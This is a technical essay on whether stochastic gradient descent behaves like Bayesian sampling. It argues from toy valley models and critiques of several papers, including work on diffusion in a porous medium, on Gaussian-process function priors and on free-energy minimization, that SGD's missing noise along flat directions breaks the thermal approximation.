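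The main problem in a flat valley is that SGD has no noise along the valley, not that the noise varies in strength. On the floor of the straight valley, the noise covariance is the same everywhere, but it is zero in the v direction. The author also suggested placing SGD on a torus, where isotropic noise always has a stationary distribution. If the straight valley closes into a ring, Langevin dynamics spreads evenly around it, but SGD never leaves its starting value of v.

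The author later used the formula to predict a learning rate η. If the noise is isotropic with variance σ² per parameter, the density matches the posterior on n data points when η = 2B/(nσ²), which agrees with the formula of Mandt and colleagues. The author guessed that σ² is about one divided by the number of parameters. With a batch size B of a million tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter, this gives η = 100,000. Practical learning rates are far below 1, and the author accepted that the account was probably missing something important.

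A comment under *my impression of singular learning theory* gives a useful test case, in which the model predicts θ₁θ₂x and the loss uses a single data point with x = 1 and target 0. The loss is θ₁²θ₂², and its minima form two crossing lines. The commenter takes singular learning theory to imply that gradient descent is more likely to end up at the crossing.

With one data point, every batch is the same, so SGD has no noise. At small learning rates, θ₁² − θ₂² stays constant, so a run from (1, 0.5) ends at (0.87, 0). If both parameters start as independent standard normal variables, 2% of runs end within 0.1 of the crossing. With the same normal distribution as the prior, the posterior has 8% of its mass there if the likelihood is proportional to exp(−2,000L), and 43% if it is proportional to exp(−2,000,000L).

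The result is different if the targets are unpredictable. With standard normal inputs and targets, the excess loss is ½θ₁²θ₂² and the minima are the same two lines. As with the linear unit discussed earlier, SGD noise shrinks θ₁² − θ₂² towards zero, so SGD approaches the crossing by drift. Halving the loss barely changes how volume concentrates there, so volume does not explain why SGD reaches the crossing in only one version of the model.

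Research papers still rely on the thermal approximation. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* defends its Bayesian approach by citing Mandt and colleagues for the claim that Langevin dynamics or a tempered posterior often approximates SGD. Their result requires positive curvature in every direction, which networks with rescaling symmetries lack unless weight decay supplies it. *degeneracies are sticky for sgd* lists isotropic noise among the assumptions that deep learning tends to violate. The grokking paper's main argument depends less on the approximation, because it uses theory to rank basins and experiments to determine when SGD moves between them.

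### Diffusion through a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) give the most detailed theory of SGD as nearly Bayesian. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are the low-loss parameters. They conclude that the local steady state of plain SGD, if one exists, is a tempered posterior adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region.

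The theory combines the learning coefficient λ with two exponents that describe the motion. If the distance from the starting point grows as t^(1/d_w), then d_w is the walk dimension. It is 2 for Brownian motion and larger for slower spreading. If the volume of visited parameters grows as t^(d_s/2), then d_s is the spectral dimension. The Alexander–Orbach relation, from the physics of porous materials, connects the three quantities:

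d_w = 2λ/d_s.

If SGD spreads more slowly than Brownian motion, d_w is above 2 and d_s is therefore below λ. At a chosen length scale ξ, the theory gives the diffusion coefficient

D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

Wherever D_ξ is constant, the steady state is proportional to exp(−ηL/D_ξ), a Gibbs density with temperature D_ξ/η.

Using the single number D_ξ assumes isotropic noise, whereas describing SGD noise requires a matrix. In their appendix, Hennick and De Baerdemacker start with the diffusion matrix (η/B)H, where H is the Hessian. They show that a low-rank matrix approximates it well because most curvatures are close to zero. Most directions therefore receive almost no noise. In the next lemma, they nevertheless replace the matrix with a multiple of the identity, on the grounds that the difference between the two goes to zero as η/B does.

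The difference between the two matrices vanishes only because both matrices vanish. At v = 0 in the two-parameter example, H = diag(1, 0). The closest multiple of the identity is ½I, and the error is 71% of the size of H at every learning rate. With one steep direction among a thousand, the error exceeds 99.9%. A lower learning rate slows the motion and weakens the noise, but it doesn't change the ratio of noise along the valley to noise across it, which determines whether a Gibbs density is possible. That ratio is 0 for SGD and 1 for the approximation.

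Another of their theorems explicitly assumes that diffusion is isotropic along the degenerate directions. Under that assumption, the average time to pass through a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, ε^λ, divided by the diffusion coefficient. SGD's diffusion coefficient is zero along an exact null direction, so the formula gives an infinite time.

The two-parameter example contradicts the predicted steady state. Its learning coefficient is ½ all along the valley, so the theory gives a constant D_ξ and an ordinary Gibbs density. At low temperature, within |v| ≤ 5, most of the mass of that density lies where |v| > 1, but SGD drifts to v = 0 and stays close to it.

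The bound d_s ≤ λ is doubtful even for isotropic noise. On a long valley of this shape, the length that Langevin dynamics explores grows roughly as √t, so d_s is about 1, twice the learning coefficient λ. They differ because diffusion spreads mostly in flat directions, which contribute nothing to λ. In a smooth valley, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises.

### Slow displacement and what causes it

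Hennick and De Baerdemacker fit a power law t^α to the distance the weights have moved, estimate the learning coefficient λ, and calculate the spectral dimension as d_s = 2λα, without measuring it separately. When λ is positive, it cancels from the condition d_s ≤ λ, so testing that condition amounts to testing whether α ≤ ½. The table gives their results, with a last column calculated from α. For Brownian motion, the factor in that column would be 3.2.

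| Model | λ | d_s | α | Growth in distance for ten times as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 | × 2.1 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 | × 2.1 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 | × 3.1 |
| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 | × 1.01 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 | × 1.01 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 | × 1.002 |

The last three models are image networks, and their weights hardly moved. Hennick and De Baerdemacker first fitted a new output layer with Adam, then ran SGD for k = 2,000 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.00001. In a run this short, the weights have time to level off only along directions with curvature above about 1/(ηk) = 50. The power law fits almost perfectly, but it would fit a nearly constant curve under any theory of how the weights move.

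The three language models started from pretrained weights and trained for 1,000 steps at the same learning rate. TinyStories-33M has an exponent close to ½, the value for Brownian motion. SGD also produces an exponent of ½ early in a run without diffusing along a valley, because its variance in a slightly curved direction initially grows in proportion to the number of steps. Langevin noise would spread the weights much further in those directions, but the exponent does not measure the size of the spread.

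Exponents below ½ don't require a porous medium either, because the spread across a valley takes longer to level off in flatter directions. If the number of directions with curvature above h is proportional to h^(−p), with p between 0 and 1, the squared distance grows as k^p over k steps. With p = ⅔, the distance grows as k^⅓, much as in TinyStories-1M, although nothing moves along the valley floor. With isotropic noise, the spread would keep growing freely along the many flattest directions and bring the exponent close to ½. A low exponent is therefore weak evidence against free diffusion along valleys.

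Drift can produce the same pattern. In the two-parameter example, SGD starting at v = 3 moves a distance of 3(1 − exp(−k/200,000)) in k steps. This distance grows in proportion to k at first, and the local exponent falls to ⅓ after about 380,000 steps. Hennick and De Baerdemacker likewise report that networks move faster than Brownian motion early in training and more slowly later.

*Rethinking the limiting dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) also found that networks keep moving according to a power law long after their performance has converged. Kunin and colleagues attribute the exponent to the interaction between the training settings, the structure of the gradient noise, and the Hessian. This explanation does not require fractal geometry.

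The estimates of the spectral dimension d_s also vary widely between networks that differ only in their initial weights. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 50 such networks on MNIST. The estimates of d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5, while those of λ stayed between 18.4 and 23.8. If d_s described how SGD spreads through a region of given λ, one would expect it to vary less between these networks.

The distance covered in a single run reflects both drift and diffusion. Ignashin and colleagues used many runs from the same starting point, which can separate the two because the average movement is drift and the spread between runs is diffusion.

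### The comparison with SGLD on two moons

Hennick and De Baerdemacker also compare SGD with an approximate posterior directly. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on 512 points of the two-moons data set, two interlocking crescents. They ran SGD from 500 random initializations for 200 epochs, or 800 steps, at a learning rate of 0.01. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share of SGD solutions in each cluster with the share of SGLD samples.

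SGD favoured one cluster more strongly than the posterior did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions agreed closely, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose this ξ by comparing how well the theoretical SGD distribution fit the observed one at different values. Small changes in ξ can have a large effect. With the ResNet18 values in the table, D_ξ is ξ^(−251), so lowering ξ from 1 to 0.99 would raise the temperature about twelvefold.

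The SGLD chains started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest estimated λ, so the reference distribution was not independent of SGD. Each SGD run had its own initial weights and contributed one endpoint, so the cluster shares may reflect where the runs started rather than exploration during training. Starting all 500 runs from the same weights would show how much SGD noise contributes.

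### Sampling functions from random starting points

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) makes the strongest experimental case. It compares two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD finds f from random initial weights. P_B(f|S) is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce f, given that they fit S. Two networks count as the same function if they give the same labels on a chosen test set.

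Mingard and colleagues estimated P_SGD by training between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment and counting how often each function appeared. They estimated P_B with Gaussian processes, which describe very wide networks with random weights. The two probabilities correlated closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images, film reviews and other data. P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions at the top of this range.

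An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), found similar agreement when networks learned a Boolean function. It compared Adam and another variant of SGD with uniform sampling of the parameters that fit the training data, and discussed cases where SGD might differ from such sampling.

Random initialization can weight functions by volume on its own, so this agreement does not require SGD to explore. Mingard and colleagues describe P_SGD as measuring the size of a function's basin of attraction, the set of initial weights from which training reaches that function. In their main experiments, training stopped after the first error-free epoch, so SGD had little time to move along a valley.

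In linear regression, initialization alone can reproduce the posterior exactly. In the earlier example with training inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), training fits the first two weights and never changes the third. If the initial weights are independent and standard normal, the third weight is still standard normal across runs after training. Conditioning the initial distribution on an exact fit gives the same result. The match depends on there being no noise along the null direction, because free diffusion would widen the third weight's distribution. The match also holds for any other linear regression that can fit its data exactly, if the initial weights are normal and isotropic.

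In nonlinear models, basins of attraction and volumes can differ. In the two-parameter example, if noiseless gradient descent with small steps starts from points spread evenly over |u| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 5, about 78% of the runs end beyond |v| = 1, while 62% of the posterior mass lies there. The discrepancy is larger for the crossing lines of the θ₁θ₂ model, because the posterior concentrates at the crossing as data accumulate, while the distribution of end points stays the same.

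Mingard and colleagues also tested Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, which rescale the gradient and so change the shape of the noise. The agreement with P_B persisted, with small differences between optimizers. If noise-driven exploration caused the agreement, changing the noise should have had a larger effect.

Comparing functions also gives little information about where SGD ends within a valley. All minima of the θ₁θ₂ model give the same function, so P_SGD and P_B are both 1 even though the parameter distributions are very different. Commenters under *my impression of singular learning theory* noticed that the post concerns which function is likely, whereas singular learning theory also concerns which parameter is likely.

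The learning coefficient λ plays no direct role in these results either. In several experiments, P_B requires only that the network label every training example correctly. Small changes to the weights usually leave these labels unchanged, so the parameters that meet this requirement fill regions of full dimension. P_B measures the volume of these regions, while λ describes how volume shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum. The experiments therefore support a Bayesian account of which functions networks learn, but they do not show that SGD tends to find parameters with low λ among those that implement the same function.

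### Free energy with a fitted temperature

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, propose that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimizes U − TS, where U is the average training loss and S is the entropy of the distribution of weights that SGD settles into. They measure U and S at many learning rates and define the temperature T as the slope dU/dS, rather than assuming isotropic noise or setting T = η/(2B). The hypothesis holds if this temperature rises with the learning rate and each observed distribution has the lowest free energy among those measured.

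They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps, keeping the weights on a sphere of fixed radius. In a small network that could not fit all the training data, loss and entropy both rose with the learning rate and the hypothesis held. A larger network behaved similarly at moderate learning rates. At low learning rates, its temperature fell towards zero during training, because the gradients on individual examples shrank as the network fitted those examples.

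A process can pass this test without having a Gibbs distribution. Near a quadratic minimum with C = H, SGD has variance T = η/(2B) in every direction. The average excess loss is T/2 times the sum of the curvatures, and the entropy of d parameters is (d/2) log T plus a constant. The slope dU/dS is therefore T times the average curvature. This slope rises with the learning rate, and each distribution minimizes the free energy among those SGD produces at different learning rates.

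Suppose the two curvatures are 1 and 0.0001. The fitted temperature is then about T/2, and a Gibbs density at that temperature has variances of about T/2 and 5,000T. SGD has a variance of T in both directions. The Gibbs density has a lower free energy, but the test does not include it as an alternative.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues estimate entropy from the distances between 1,000 weight vectors within a sliding window of the training run. This measures the local spread of SGD, which may differ from the entropy in the Bayesian free energy. The Bayesian entropy counts all low-loss parameters in a region, whether or not SGD visits them. The estimator also multiplies the logarithm of these distances by the total number of parameters, so doubling the spread in a few noisy directions raises the estimate as if the spread had doubled in every direction, including those without noise.

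Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) make the noise assumption explicit in a related paper, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, on networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of the weights. They first assume isotropic noise on the sphere of weight directions, which gives a Gibbs density. If weight decay is the pressure p and the volume is V = r²/2, where r is the length of the weight vector, the stationary state obeys the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2 for d parameters.

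They acknowledge that isotropy fails in real networks and replace the loss with an unknown potential Φ. The stationary density is then proportional to exp(−Φ/T₀), where T₀ depends on the training settings. Any positive density has this form for some Φ, and it automatically minimizes the matching free energy. The substantive assumption is that the same Φ applies at every learning rate. Φ need not be flat along valleys of the loss, so the volume of low-loss parameters does not determine the stationary density.

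Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the theory on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 parameters, choosing a small model to avoid the vanishing gradients of overparameterized networks. Because Φ is unknown, they could directly check only the predicted length of the weight vector and a relation between entropy, learning rate and weight decay κ:

∂S/∂(log η) − ∂S/∂(log κ) = (d − 1)/2.

The two sides agreed to within about 3%.

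This relation does not depend on the shape of the noise. If the trace of the noise covariance is constant on the unit sphere, the length r depends on the noise only through that trace and grows as (η/κ)^¼. It contributes (d − 1) log r to the entropy. The remaining entropy depends on η and κ only through their product, so its two derivatives cancel. The ideal gas law can therefore hold even if the noise is zero in many directions, and its success in networks is not evidence of isotropic noise.

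### Adding the missing noise

SGD would explore a valley in the loss if its noise moved it along the valley floor. Dropout adds such noise only when moving along the floor changes the predictions under some dropout masks. SGLD adds noise in every direction, which is why it can be used to estimate learning coefficients near a trained network.

The injected noise must also be much stronger than the minibatch noise if the process is to sample the posterior. Let each step add Gaussian noise of variance 2η/n in every direction, which is the correct amount for the posterior on n data points. In the two-parameter example with n = 2,000, η = 0.01 and B = 10, this equals the minibatch noise across the valley at v = 0. The injected noise makes v diffuse, but the minibatch noise still causes SGD's drift towards the wide part of the valley. The stationary density of v is approximately proportional to

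exp(−v²/2) · (1 + v²)^(−½),

where the exponential factor comes from that drift. Only about 23% of this density lies beyond |v| = 1, compared with 62% of the posterior on |v| ≤ 5.

A learning rate of 0.0001 reduces the minibatch noise at v = 0 to 1% of the injected noise, and the density of v then comes close to the posterior's. However, each step also adds less noise along the valley. In the straight valley, v needs 10 million steps to spread by a standard deviation of 1, compared with 100,000 at the original learning rate.
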